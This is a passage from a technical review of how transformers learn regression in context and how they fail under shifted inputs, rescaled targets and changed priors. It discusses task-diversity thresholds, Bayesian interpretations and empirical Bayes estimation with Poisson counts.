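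Hill and colleagues also looked for a sign of failure inside the network. For each context, they found the directions in which the final hidden vectors of its inputs vary most. The top two directions were nearly identical across familiar contexts, a pattern they call a spectral signature. They then fitted a region meant to contain 95% of familiar contexts. It contained 94% of new contexts from the training subspace but only 19% from the orthogonal one. For a network trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the pattern depends on the training data and not on the subspace itself.

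Contexts with a stronger signature also had lower loss. The signature is useful because checking it does not require the correct answer, but an alarm based on it would miss about a fifth of the unfamiliar contexts. The correlation also spans two very different groups of contexts, so it does not show that the signature can rank contexts by difficulty within either group.

### Rescaled targets

Multiplying the weights by ten without changing the inputs shifts the prior, which normally changes the correct posterior. Noise-free data with enough examples are an exception, because every prior with positive density at the true weights gives the same exact answer. Rescaling the targets is then as clean a test as changing the inputs.

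Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, using a 12-layer transformer, 20 examples and five Gaussian weights. They adjusted the inputs so that gradient descent would converge at the same rate on every set. When they made the targets ten times larger, the transformer's mean squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$. If its errors had grown in proportion to the targets, the rise would have been 100-fold, a million times smaller. The error of gradient descent with a fixed number of steps stayed at the same order of magnitude.

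The Gaussian training prior gives such large weights a positive density, so exact Bayesian inference still gives the right answer. But the chance of drawing weights that large in training is less than one in $10^{100}$, so minimizing the training loss did not, in practice, require the network to handle them.

Naim and colleagues trained models on polynomials with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, then widened the range at test time. The training prior gives zero probability to coefficients outside the original range, so exact Bayes under that prior has no posterior for most of the widened tests. A model that fails on these tests departs from least squares but not from Bayes. The table gives their mean squared errors for straight lines, with inputs still between −1 and 1. The last row is calculated from the distribution of the targets.

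| Range of test coefficients | ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer trained on inputs and coefficients up to ±5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| Network without attention or normalisation | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 7.77 | 41.92 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Transformer features with a ridge fit | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
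| Always predicting zero | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Least squares is exact in every column. The error of kernel ridge regression, a version of ridge regression that can fit curves, grows by a factor of about 100 from the first column to the last, as expected when the targets are ten times larger. The transformer's error grows by a factor of three million, and at ±10 it is only slightly better than predicting zero.

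Naim and colleagues identify two features of the architecture that contribute to the failure, one of which is the final normalisation. Most transformers normalise the last hidden vector before turning it into a prediction, which limits the vector's length and therefore the size of the output, however large the targets are. Predictions did settle at fixed values when the query moved far outside the training range. But a network retrained without the final normalisation had an error of 36 at ±10, so removing the limit did not solve the problem.

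The other feature is attention. When only the query moved outside its training range, the gaps between attention scores grew, and the softmax put most of its weight on very few tokens. At nine times the training range, the average first-layer attention was spread over the equivalent of 1.8 tokens.

Both effects are real, but the third row of the table suggests a more general cause. The network in that row averages a learned summary of each example, without attention or normalisation, yet it fails at least as badly as the transformer under the shift. Training a flexible network on a limited range does not ensure that it will follow the correct rule outside that range, whatever its architecture.

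### Remedies for input shift

Training on varied inputs helps, but a single linear layer benefits little because it uses the same matrix for every dataset. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* gives an example in which the training input variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1. With long contexts, the best fixed multiplier is 1/3, which is right only for inputs with variance 3. The average loss over datasets from this training distribution is a third of the loss from always predicting zero.

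The benefit is larger with more layers. Bordelon and colleagues show that if training rotates the covariance at random for each dataset, the network can no longer store an inverse that suits one orientation. It learns plain gradient descent with a single step size instead, and extra layers reduce the error by adding steps. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 0.1, the loss is then about 0.08 with one layer and 0.03 with four, in every orientation. The specialised networks had zero loss in their training orientation, but after the swap their loss was 81 with one layer and 43 million with four.

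Random rotations still do not protect against a change of scale. The four-layer network in this example learns a step size of about 1.44. Gradient descent diverges once the step size times the largest variance exceeds 2, so a 40% increase in variance is enough to make it diverge. Similarly, training the GPT-2 networks on varied covariances made them more accurate at larger input scales, but they still fell short of least squares when the average variance was nine times its training value. What is varied in training therefore matters as much as whether anything is varied, and the same is true of variety in the training tasks.

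**A wider training range** moves the failure to larger coefficients but increases the error on small ones. In the table above, the transformer trained up to ±5 is far more accurate on large coefficients, but its error on small ones is over 1,000 times that of the original. A transformer trained up to ±100 had an error of 2,218 on coefficients within ±1, thousands of times worse than predicting zero. Squared loss explains much of this. The average squared target in that training distribution is about 11 million, so an error of 2,218 is only 0.02% of that average, and reducing it would barely lower the training loss. Wide ranges therefore need a loss that measures error relative to the size of the targets.

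**Attention temperature** is a number that divides every attention score. In the one-layer linear network it also divides the prediction, so a temperature of 3 exactly corrects a tripling of every input variance. The temperature can be chosen without knowing the right answer, because the context inputs show how much the variance has changed. Demir and Doğan argue that a well-chosen temperature makes in-context learning more robust to distribution shift.

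A single temperature, however, cannot correct different changes in different directions. If the variance triples in one of two directions and stays at 1 in the other, the best temperature is 2.8. With unit weights, this temperature cuts the loss from 12 to 0.43 but shrinks the contribution of the unchanged direction to 36% of its correct size. Naim and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not help their transformers, and doubling it raised the error at ±10 from 27 to 30. They tested rescaled coefficients with ordinary inputs, though, so their result does not contradict the case for using temperature to correct for input shifts.

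**Building in the estimator** works best when the tester knows which estimator is right. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer to turn the inputs into 16 features, then fitted the outputs to those features by ridge regression. The outputs are used only in that fit, so rescaling them rescales the predictions exactly. The error rises about 114-fold from the first column of the table to the last, close to the ideal 100. The design offers no similar guarantee when the inputs change, because a transformer still computes the features from them.

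Liu and colleagues trained networks to reproduce individual steps of gradient descent, using an architecture that can multiply numbers precisely. One of these networks, applied repeatedly, reached an error of about $10^{-13}$. On shifted targets, its error grew 10,000 times less than the transformer's. The network was trained on the algorithm's steps, so this result shows that a network can learn a given algorithm, not that it would discover the algorithm from regression data.

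### Has the network learned least squares?

Hill and colleagues conclude that the transformer has not learned a regression algorithm, partly because of its errors in distribution. Once there were enough examples to determine the weights, its error was several orders of magnitude larger than that of least squares. That comparison is harsh, because least squares on noise-free data is exact up to rounding, so any approximation will have a far larger error. Their ridge regression baseline, which is certainly a regression algorithm, also had a far larger error than least squares.

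The gap is a real limit on numerical precision. Liu and colleagues found that transformers with up to 64 layers had errors of at least about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times the error of gradient descent. They trace part of this error to multiplication and prove that one layer of softmax attention cannot square a number exactly. The difference matters in a physics simulation, but noise in the data would hide it in most statistical problems.

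Another of Hill and colleagues' results fits the Bayesian account better than their own explanation. They trained a transformer on noisy outputs and tested it without noise, and it performed like ridge regression instead of least squares. They take this as evidence that the learned method depends on the training data. The dependence is the one Bayes' rule requires, because ridge is the exact posterior mean for a Gaussian prior and the training noise.

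Failure under input scaling rules out least squares as a description of the network on all inputs, but it doesn't rule out gradient descent, which diverges at a fixed step size when the inputs are large enough. Scaling the outputs is a better test because least squares, ridge regression and gradient descent started from zero are all linear in the outputs, so doubling every output in a context doubles their predictions. When Naim and colleagues multiplied the outputs by increasing factors, the transformer's predictions grew much more slowly than the outputs, which shows that the transformer is not computing any of these estimators outside its training range.

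Within the training range, the description is quite accurate. The error is 0.000009 on targets with an average square of 0.44, so the outputs nearly match the right answer, although many internal procedures could produce them. Attention can also represent the real algorithm in at least one simple case. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs a linear attention network that computes the closed-form solution for simple regression, and gives an example of a trained transformer that used this construction. That transformer was trained to predict the least-squares estimate itself, with a penalty that kept its weights small, whereas the networks that failed in the other experiments learned from ordinary regression outputs.

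A tester can check for the difference without computing a reference estimator. For both least squares and ridge regression with a prior centred on zero, multiplying every output in a context by a constant should multiply the prediction by the same constant. Multiplying every input, including the query, by a constant and leaving the outputs alone should not change the least-squares prediction. The second check applies only when the data determine the weights, because rescaling the inputs changes the correct Bayesian prediction when the data are noisy or scarce.

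## Changed priors: when a network keeps to its training tasks and when it goes beyond them

A prior shift changes the correct posterior, so a network that reproduces its training target perfectly can still give poor estimates. The clearest experiments on this train a network on a fixed list of regression tasks and test it on tasks outside the list. Some networks solve these new tasks, even though exact Bayesian inference under the training prior cannot.

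### Two estimators that disagree

The experimenter draws $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian and builds every training dataset from one of them, with fresh inputs and noise each time. The exact Bayesian estimate under this prior is the likelihood-weighted average of the $M$ vectors, called the finite-set estimator here. The test tasks use new weight vectors from the same Gaussian, and ridge regression gives the exact Bayesian estimate for that Gaussian prior.

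The two estimators can differ greatly even with a single weight. Suppose the list contains only −1 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the true weight is 3. Ten observations at $x=1$ average about 3, which makes the weight 1 about $e^{240}$ times as likely as −1. The finite-set estimate is therefore 1, with a squared error of 4, and more data only increase the odds in favor of 1. Ridge regression multiplies the average by 10/10.25. Its expected squared error is 0.029, of which 0.024 comes from noise and 0.005 from shrinkage.

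The ranking reverses on training tasks, where the finite-set estimator is more accurate than ridge. If the true weight is 1, the finite-set estimator has almost no error, while ridge has an error of 0.024. A network that behaves like ridge after training on this list has therefore not minimised its training loss.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that the exact posterior concentrates on the true task as the context grows, if the training prior has positive density at that task and meets some regularity conditions. A training prior over a finite list of tasks fails the density condition for every task not on the list.

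### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues ran this experiment in 2023 with eight weights, up to 16 examples per context and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million contexts. When trained on up to about 64 tasks, it matched the finite-set estimator on those tasks and did much worse than ridge on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved away from the finite-set estimator and towards ridge on both kinds of task. With $2^{15}$ training tasks, it was as accurate as ridge even on weight vectors midway between two training vectors, where the finite-set estimator failed.

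To locate the change, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more training contexts per task. More data should bring a network closer to the finite-set estimator, because that estimator minimises the training loss. It did so with up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384). With $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) or more, extra data brought the network closer to ridge, even on the training tasks. Raventós and colleagues call the point where the effect reverses the task-diversity threshold. Doubling the batch size and doubling the number of training steps gave the same threshold.

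The list is still too sparse at that point to explain the result. A typical new weight vector has length 2.8 and lies about 0.9 from its nearest neighbour among $2^{15}$ random ones, whereas the ridge estimate from 16 examples is within about 0.5 of the new vector. The list would need almost four million tasks to contain a neighbour that close.

With $2^{15}$ training tasks, the finite-set estimator and exact Bayes under the Gaussian prior still have clearly different training losses. Sixteen examples give about 22 bits of information about a Gaussian weight vector, while identifying one of $2^{15}$ tasks takes 15 bits. The finite-set estimator's log loss over the whole context is therefore at least 7 bits lower. Raventós and colleagues trained with squared error, but their network also gave up some accuracy on its training tasks.

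The threshold rose to about $2^{15}$ with 16 weights and $2^{16}$ with 32, roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A list that covered the space densely would have to grow exponentially with that number. A bound in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* has a similar limitation. It includes a term for the Wasserstein distance between the training and test task distributions, but with eight weights, the distance between a random list and the Gaussian it was drawn from falls only as the eighth root of the list's length. Going from 64 tasks to $2^{15}$ roughly halves this distance, while the network's behaviour changes completely.

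Model size also affects the threshold. For a smaller transformer with four layers, the threshold was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Widening the main network made no difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

### Whether the threshold is permanent

A network above the threshold might need more training before it settles on the finite-set estimator. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training small transformers for two million steps, or about a billion contexts. With short task lists, the network first approached ridge and later moved away from it, a pattern that later papers call transient generalisation. The turning point came later as the number of tasks $M$ grew, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$. Beyond $2^{10}$ tasks this scaling no longer held, and the network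 kept getting closer to ridge until training ended. They take the break in scaling as evidence of different learning dynamics rather than too little training.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, disagree. They model a network's prediction as a weighted average of the finite-set estimator's prediction and that of exact Bayes under the full task distribution. The log of the ratio between the two weights is

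$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-C,$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the finite-set estimator's advantage in training loss. $C$ measures how much more complex that estimator is, which they estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. Early in training $C$ dominates and the network behaves like ridge. The loss term grows with $N$ and eventually overtakes it, after

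$$N^*=\Big(\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

steps. A longer list raises $C$ and lowers $\Delta L$, so the wait grows faster than the number of tasks. With only three fitted constants, the model explained 97% of the variance in transformers' predictions on linear regression. It also reproduced the effect of width, with wider networks staying closer to the finite-set estimator.

Wurgaft and colleagues report that networks drift slowly towards the finite-set estimator even with many tasks, while Raventós and colleagues report that they move closer to ridge. The findings are compatible because Raventós and colleagues measured a network's distance from ridge, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured its position relative to both estimators. Suppose a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.10 to 0.09 while its distance from the finite-set estimator falls from 0.12 to 0.08. The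 network has moved closer to ridge, but it is now closer to the finite-set estimator than to ridge. The drift that Wurgaft and colleagues plot also comes from a different problem, predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn.

A network trained on enough tasks may never memorise them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. With few chains, the networks learned to identify which training chain had produced a sequence. Networks trained on more chains learned to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works on new chains, but later switched to identifying training chains. The time before this switch grew steeply as the number of chains approached a second,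 higher threshold. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above this threshold the network continues to estimate the probabilities indefinitely, because it lacks the capacity to store so many chains.

They also found that the two behaviours use different circuits, so going beyond the training tasks, at least in this setting, is not just a less precise form of keeping to them. For the general solution, attention finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads off what followed them. To identify a training chain, the network instead summarises the whole sequence and uses the summary to retrieve stored transition probabilities.

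### Training on part of a sphere

Task diversity depends on more than the number of tasks. Goddard and colleagues used training weight vectors of length 1 that lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, and they varied that angle to change how much of the sphere the vectors covered. They trained twelve transformers, with angles from 15° to 180°, on regressions with ten weights and 50 examples per context.

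Without noise, networks trained on angles below about 120° were accurate only on directions inside their training range. Networks trained on larger angles had low, nearly equal error in every direction, including the one opposite the centre of the range. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

The networks did better than exact Bayes. At a test angle of 175°, the nearest vector permitted by a 120° training range is 55° away, which gives an expected squared error of 0.85. The network trained on that range did as well at 175° as on its training directions. Networks trained on ranges as narrow as 45° also went some way beyond them.

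The extrapolation is smaller than these angles suggest. With ten weights, a 120° range leaves out only 6% of the sphere, and a 135° range less than 1%. If a network used a uniform prior over the whole sphere instead of the 120° range, its total log loss over a context would rise by at most 0.06 nats, so training barely penalises ignoring the boundary. For a 45° range the maximum increase is 4.9 nats, which is enough for training to favour learning the restriction. However, the size of the excluded region cannot fully explain the transition, which stayed near 120° even with three weights, where that range leaves out 25% of the sphere.

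Goddard and colleagues then varied both the angle and the number of tasks across 480 networks, each trained on a list of four to 2,048 weight vectors. Networks with short lists failed on new tasks even inside the training range. Those with long lists from a narrow range handled new tasks inside that range but not outside it. Only networks with long lists from a wide range succeeded everywhere. The critical angle did not move when the depth changed from two layers to ten, unlike the threshold of the small transformer in the earlier experiment. The number of training tasks is therefore of little use for predicting where a network will work unless the tester also reports how the tasks are spread.

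### Kernel regression and underfitting

A network might go beyond its training tasks by discovering a general algorithm during training. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) tested whether this is necessary. They used kernel regression, which cannot discover such an algorithm because its features are fixed functions of the context and training only chooses how to combine them.

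Kernel regression nevertheless reproduced the main effects. It first predicted from the average training task, then came close to ridge and solved new tasks, and finally approached the finite-set estimator. The authors explain this by splitting the finite-set estimator into polynomial terms in the context and the query, which the kernel learns in order of degree. The degree-one term uses only the average training task. If that average is zero, the main degree-three term estimates the weights by

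$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i,$$

for $n$ examples, $d$ weights and inputs with unit variance. This works for any weight vector because nothing in it refers to a particular task on the list. Terms of higher degree depend on higher-order statistics of the listed vectors, such as their skewness, and pull predictions towards those vectors. A Gaussian has no such statistics beyond its mean and covariance. The kernel therefore solves new tasks while it is still underfitting its training objective.

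Turnbull and Simon predicted from this theory that a few well-placed training tasks should be enough for a network to solve new ones, if the higher-order terms cause memorisation and the lower ones suffice for new tasks. They confirmed this with four weight vectors in three dimensions that had zero mean and equal variance in every direction, which makes them the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A fixed-feature network trained on contexts of 96 examples began to fit the degree-three term after about a million training contexts. Once it had learned that term, it solved new tasks almost perfectly, and it had still not memorised the four training tasks after a billion contexts.

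The formula for $\hat w$ also gives the prediction of the one-layer linear attention network analysed in the previous section, and it is not very accurate on short contexts. With eight weights, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, its squared error per weight is 0.37, compared with about 0.03 for ridge. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues came much closer to ridge, so the degree-three term cannot fully describe what they learned.

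A broader version of the idea, which does not depend on that term, holds that networks learn the mean and covariance of the training tasks before their higher-order statistics. Turnbull and Simon tested this on 12-layer transformers with 256 training tasks, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Every list of training tasks had zero mean and equal variance in all directions, and the lists differed mainly in their fourth-order statistics, which describe how heavy the tails are.

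All the networks first approached ridge. Those trained on ordinary Gaussian draws then began to memorise. Networks whose tasks had 30% of the usual fourth-order deviation from a Gaussian began later, and those whose tasks had none did not begin during the run. The last two groups both used symmetric lists of tasks, so skewness cannot explain the difference between them. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are, not on how many there are. On this view, longer lists help because their statistics are closer to those of the Gaussian they were drawn from.

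Another result from Raventós and colleagues limits that conclusion. When they drew the training tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks trained on enough tasks matched the best estimator for the Laplace prior rather than ridge regression. Transformers can therefore learn higher-order statistics of the whole task population without memorising individual tasks.

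*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) also compares a kernel learner with a learner that adapts its features. Training on more tasks narrowed the gap between seen and unseen tasks for both. The kernel learner became less accurate on its training tasks, while the feature learner mainly improved on unseen ones. Feature learning may thus allow a learner to generalise with less loss of accuracy on its training tasks, even if generalising does not require it.

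### Is the network Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues use the word "non-Bayesian" in their title because their networks depart from exact Bayes under the training prior. But ridge regression is exact Bayes under a Gaussian prior, so part of the disagreement is about which prior to compare a network against. Accounts differ on whether trained networks are Bayesian under the training prior, are Bayesian under a smoother implicit prior, or make predictions that no prior would reproduce.

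Networks trained on few tasks are described quite well as Bayesian estimators under their training prior. Ma and colleagues also build their theory on this description, treating the trained transformer as the posterior mean under that prior. In their experiment, the error hardly changed when the test tasks came from a different mixture of smooth and rough functions. That is a milder shift than testing on tasks outside a finite list, because the training prior already covers the test functions. The description fails for networks above the threshold, which have a higher loss on their own training tasks than the finite-set estimator does.

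If a network departs from the Bayesian answer on shifted data, that is weaker evidence against it computing that answer than a departure on familiar data would be. Liu and colleagues found smaller departures at unfamiliar noise levels with 65,536 training tasks than with 4,096. Their training prior gives a noise level of 2 or more a probability of about one in three million, and a level of 4 or more about one in $10^{17}$. The networks were almost certainly never trained on such noise, so the result doesn't settle how they compute their answers on familiar data.

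A network with limited precision might blur the listed tasks together and so act like a Bayesian estimator with a smoother prior. Raventós and colleagues tested this by building such an estimator, replacing each listed vector with a small Gaussian centred on it and choosing the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still had a lower error than this estimator.

That result rules out only one kind of smoothing. Adding a Gaussian of variance $s^2$ around each vector raises the total variance of the prior from about 1 to $1+s^2$, so this estimator cannot reach the correct prior at any width. Moving the centres towards zero at the same time would keep the variance at 1, and with enough smoothing the prior would become exactly the standard Gaussian. The kernel results suggest another candidate, a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues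 also leave open which prior would produce the errors they measured.

The weighted average in the model of Wurgaft and colleagues generally does not correspond to any prior, although it looks Bayesian. Its weights depend on the amount of training and the number of tasks but stay fixed as the context grows. A Bayesian who was unsure whether the task came from the list of training tasks would update those weights with every example.

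The table illustrates the difference with expected squared errors for the one-weight example, where the listed weights are −1 and 1. The training task has weight 1 and the new task has weight 3. The third estimator is exact Bayes under a prior that puts half its probability on the listed weights and half on a standard Gaussian.

| Estimator | Training task, 10 observations | New task, 10 observations | New task, 100 observations |
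|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-set estimator | 0.000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.0025 |
| Exact Bayes, half list and half Gaussian | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.0025 |
| Equal average of finite-set and ridge | 0.006 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

The last two rows are indistinguishable on the training task. On the new task, ten observations favour the Gaussian half of the prior by a factor of more than $10^{32}$, so the Bayesian estimator switches to ridge regression, while the fixed average stays between the two answers however many observations it gets. A tester can therefore distinguish these accounts by plotting error on new tasks against context length.

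On new tasks midway between training tasks, the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on $2^{10}$ tasks had errors between those of the finite-set estimator and ridge. This looks more like a fixed average than like the half-and-half prior. But they averaged the reported error over all context lengths, and short contexts would produce an intermediate error under either account.

### Reading the prior from the network's own predictions

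A network's point predictions show only its posterior mean, and many priors can produce the same one. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two weights and one observation. A Gaussian prior and a prior with a spike produce the same posterior mean, but for some queries the predictive distribution has one peak under one prior and two under the other. Comparing point predictions with a reference, as Raventós and colleagues did, cannot distinguish the two priors.

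Their method instead uses a network that outputs a whole predictive distribution. The method samples an output for a new input, adds the pair to the context, and repeats this many times. A least-squares fit to the completed sequence then gives one draw of the weights. These draws come from the network's implicit prior if the context starts empty, and from its implicit posterior if the context starts with real data.

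With eight training tasks, the network's implicit prior matched the list of training tasks rather than the Gaussian they were drawn from. Its implicit posterior matched the finite-set posterior on contexts from training tasks, but matched neither that posterior nor the Gaussian one on contexts from new tasks. Someone who tested only training tasks would have described the network as Bayesian under its training prior, but that description fails on new tasks. In the urn problem, by contrast, the network stayed close to the finite-set posterior even on new tasks.

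Aswadi and colleagues give two possible reasons for the mismatch in regression. The network may really depart from both references, or the method may fail because no single prior would produce all of the network's predictions. Under any prior over tasks with independent examples, a dataset's probability does not depend on the order of its examples. Trained networks meet this condition only approximately, and attempts to verify the weaker conditions the method needs have so far been inconclusive.

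Changing the order of the examples also directly tests for the fixed average. Suppose one estimator always predicts heads with probability 1/2 and another starts from a uniform prior over the coin's bias. Averaging their predictions equally at each step gives the sequence heads, heads, tails a probability of 0.109, but heads, tails, heads a probability of 0.104. Any prior over coins would give both sequences the same probability. The same check on a trained network requires only the product of its predicted probabilities under different orderings, with no reference posterior. If the product changes by more than the network's ordinary approximation error, no prior describes the network exactly. If it does not change, the network may be Bayesian under some prior, which need not be the one used in training.

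*Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares the trained network numerically with exact Bayes and doesn't assume that they match. This is safer here because the same architecture can match the finite-set estimator, ridge regression or neither, depending on its training tasks, its size, how long it was trained and which contexts it receives.

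## Training on many priors and supplying the prior at test time

A network trained under a single prior does not learn how its answers should change under another. One remedy is to draw a new prior for every training dataset, so that the network has to infer the prior from the data. Another is to give the network information about the prior as an extra input, which a user can change at test time. Both turn a prior shift into an in-distribution problem, as long as training covered priors like the new one.

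### Empirical Bayes with Poisson counts

Suppose a hockey league has 512 players, each with an unknown scoring rate θ, and a player's goals in a season follow a Poisson distribution with that mean. If the distribution of rates across players (the prior) were known, the formula given earlier for Poisson means would give the best estimate of each player's rate from that player's count. In an empirical Bayes problem the prior is unknown, but every count depends on it, so the 512 counts together contain a good deal of information about it.

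The oldest solution, which Herbert Robbins proposed in the 1950s, replaces each probability in the formula with an observed frequency. If $N(x)$ players scored $x$ goals, the estimate for a player with $x$ goals is $(x+1)N(x+1)/N(x)$. This estimate is very unstable for rare counts. Under an exponential prior with mean 1, a league of 512 players would contain on average one player with eight goals and 0.5 with nine. If exactly one player scores eight, the correct estimate for that player is 4.5, but Robbins's method gives 0 if nobody scores nine and 9 if one player does.

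Nonparametric maximum likelihood (NPMLE) instead finds the prior that makes all the counts most probable, then applies the exact formula with that prior. *Empirical Bayes estimation* (2022) compares NPMLE with Robbins' estimator in theory. According to the summary of this result in *Empirical Bayes via ERM and Rademacher complexities* (2023), NPMLE has the best possible regret for heavy-tailed priors, while Robbins' estimator provably fails. However, NPMLE has to solve an optimisation problem for every new dataset, which a trained network does not.

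Regret is an estimator's mean squared error minus the Bayes risk under the true prior. It measures the extra error from not knowing that prior. Under the exponential prior, the Bayes risk is 0.5 and using each raw count as the estimate has a mean squared error of 1, so its regret is 0.5. Some results give the total regret over all $n$ parameters, which would be 256 for the 512 players, so a reader has to check which version a paper uses.

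### One training distribution for every prior on a range

A network that learns to do this needs a training distribution over priors. *Universal priors* proves that a very simple one is enough. For each training dataset, the program picks $k$ points uniformly between 0 and an upper limit $A$ and gives them random weights, with every possible weighting equally likely. It draws $n$ rates from these weighted points and one Poisson count from each rate. The number of points grows slowly with $n$, in proportion to $\log n/\log\log n$. The exact Bayes estimator for this process then satisfies

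$$\mathrm{Regret}\le C\,\frac{(\log n)^3}{n\,(\log\log n)^2}$$

for every test prior between 0 and $A$, including smooth ones that training never produces. The bound tends to zero and is only a factor of $\log n$ above the best that any estimator can guarantee. The paper calls such a training distribution universal. The theorem doesn't give a value for $C$, which depends on $A$, so it predicts how regret shrinks but not its size for 512 counts.

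A prior on a few points can replace a smooth prior because Poisson noise makes their count distributions nearly the same. For example, suppose one prior spreads rates evenly between 4 and 6, and another puts half its probability on 4.42 and half on 5.58. The probability of any event differs by at most 0.0004 between the two count distributions. The proof therefore only requires the training distribution to put enough probability on priors that produce nearly the right distribution of counts. The exact estimate of one player's rate applies the known-prior formula to an average of the possible priors, weighted by how well they fit the other players' counts. As $n$ grows, the weights concentrate on priors whose count distributions are close to the true one. With a finite list of training tasks, the weights can't concentrate this way for a task outside the list.

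The theorem concerns the exact Bayes estimator, and the paper assumes that a trained transformer is close to it. The paper's experiments test this assumption with networks trained on lists of two, five or ten priors, for which the exact answer is easy to compute. The networks' distance from the exact estimator was small compared with that estimator's regret. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the lists were deliberately chosen to make the regret large, and a list of ten priors is a much easier problem than the full training distribution. The paper also proves that a finite number of training datasets is enough, but the number in the proof grows faster than any power of $n$.

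Closeness to exact Bayes on average also doesn't guarantee closeness for a particular test prior. Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap between one kind of trained transformer and exact Bayes, but only on average over the training tasks. If each training prior is made of ten random points between 0 and 50, only about one in 13 million puts 90% of its weight below 2. A population in which nearly everyone scores less than twice a season is ordinary, yet it would hardly ever appear in training. The exact estimator still adapts to it, but the training loss would barely change if the network did not.

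Even the exact estimator fails when the true rate is outside the range. If $A$ is 50 and a player's true rate is 80, the estimate can't exceed 50, so the squared error is at least 900 no matter how many counts the network receives.

### Tests on unseen priors and longer inputs

Teh and colleagues had already found in 2025 that this kind of training works. They trained transformers with 18 and 24 layers, but only about 25,600 parameters each, on datasets of 512 counts with rates between 0 and 50. Some of the training priors came from half-random neural networks, and the others came from a Dirichlet process, which makes many players share the same rate. The tests included two kinds of prior absent from training: random weights on an evenly spaced grid, and the worst-case prior, under which exact Bayes has the largest possible error for rates in this range.

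On the grid priors, the transformers had at most about half the regret of NPMLE, even with 1,024 or 2,048 counts. On the worst-case prior, both transformers beat NPMLE with up to 512 counts. With 1,024 counts, only the 18-layer transformer did, and with 2,048, NPMLE beat both. The transformers' regret kept falling on longer inputs, but NPMLE's fell faster.

*Universal priors* explains why. These transformers have no position encodings, so their estimates depend on the proportions of the different counts in the input, not on how many there are, as with the coin-flip network described earlier. The paper proves that an exact estimator extended to longer inputs in this way raises the likelihood to the power $n/n_{\text{test}}$. A network trained on $n = 512$ counts would treat $n_{\text{test}} = 2{,}048$ counts as if they were worth 512. The longer input gives more accurate proportions, but the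 network still relies too much on its training distribution, and the guaranteed regret stays near $1/n$ instead of falling towards $1/n_{\text{test}}$. In experiments, trained transformers best matched exact calculations that used a power close to the predicted one.

Adding a second family of priors to the training distribution raised regret less than varying the range of the rates did. On priors from the neural family, the 24-layer network trained on both families had a regret only 0.008 higher than one trained on that family alone. The regret of a network trained only on the Dirichlet family was another 1.0 higher. When Teh and colleagues also varied the upper limit of the rates between 10 and 150 in training, average regret on the original range rose by 18.5% for the 18-layer network and 23.4% for the 24-layer one, though both still beat NPMLE. Squared loss may explain part of the increase,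 as it did for the wide coefficient ranges described earlier.

Using a single cautious prior works much worse than adapting to the data. Exact Bayes under the worst-case prior minimises the largest possible error on the range, but its average regret on the neural priors was 14.7, almost the same as the 14.8 for the raw counts. A simple empirical Bayes method that fits an increasing function to the counts had a regret of 5.6 at 512 counts.

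The same networks made predictions on real data without further training. They used one season's goals to predict the next season's in hockey, hits early in a season to predict later hits in baseball, and word counts at the start of a book to predict word counts in the rest. The table gives the percentage reduction in root mean squared error compared with using the raw count.

| Data | Robbins | NPMLE | 18 layers | 24 layers |
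|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey, all skaters | −30.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hockey, defenders | −19.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Baseball, batting | −32.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Books | −4.6 | 10.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

The transformers' lead over NPMLE is small, and for all skaters it is within the range of chance. These errors also include randomness in the later counts that no estimator can predict, so they do not measure the regret. The transformers' clearest practical advantage is that they were about 100 times faster than NPMLE.

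### Changing the mix of easy and hard tasks

A mixture of task types is another way to train on many priors. Ma and colleagues trained on regression functions of several levels of smoothness (roughly, how many derivatives a function has) and tested on one level at a time. Smoother functions are easier because nearby examples say more about each other. Their theorem states that a large enough transformer with enough training data has an error of order

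$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

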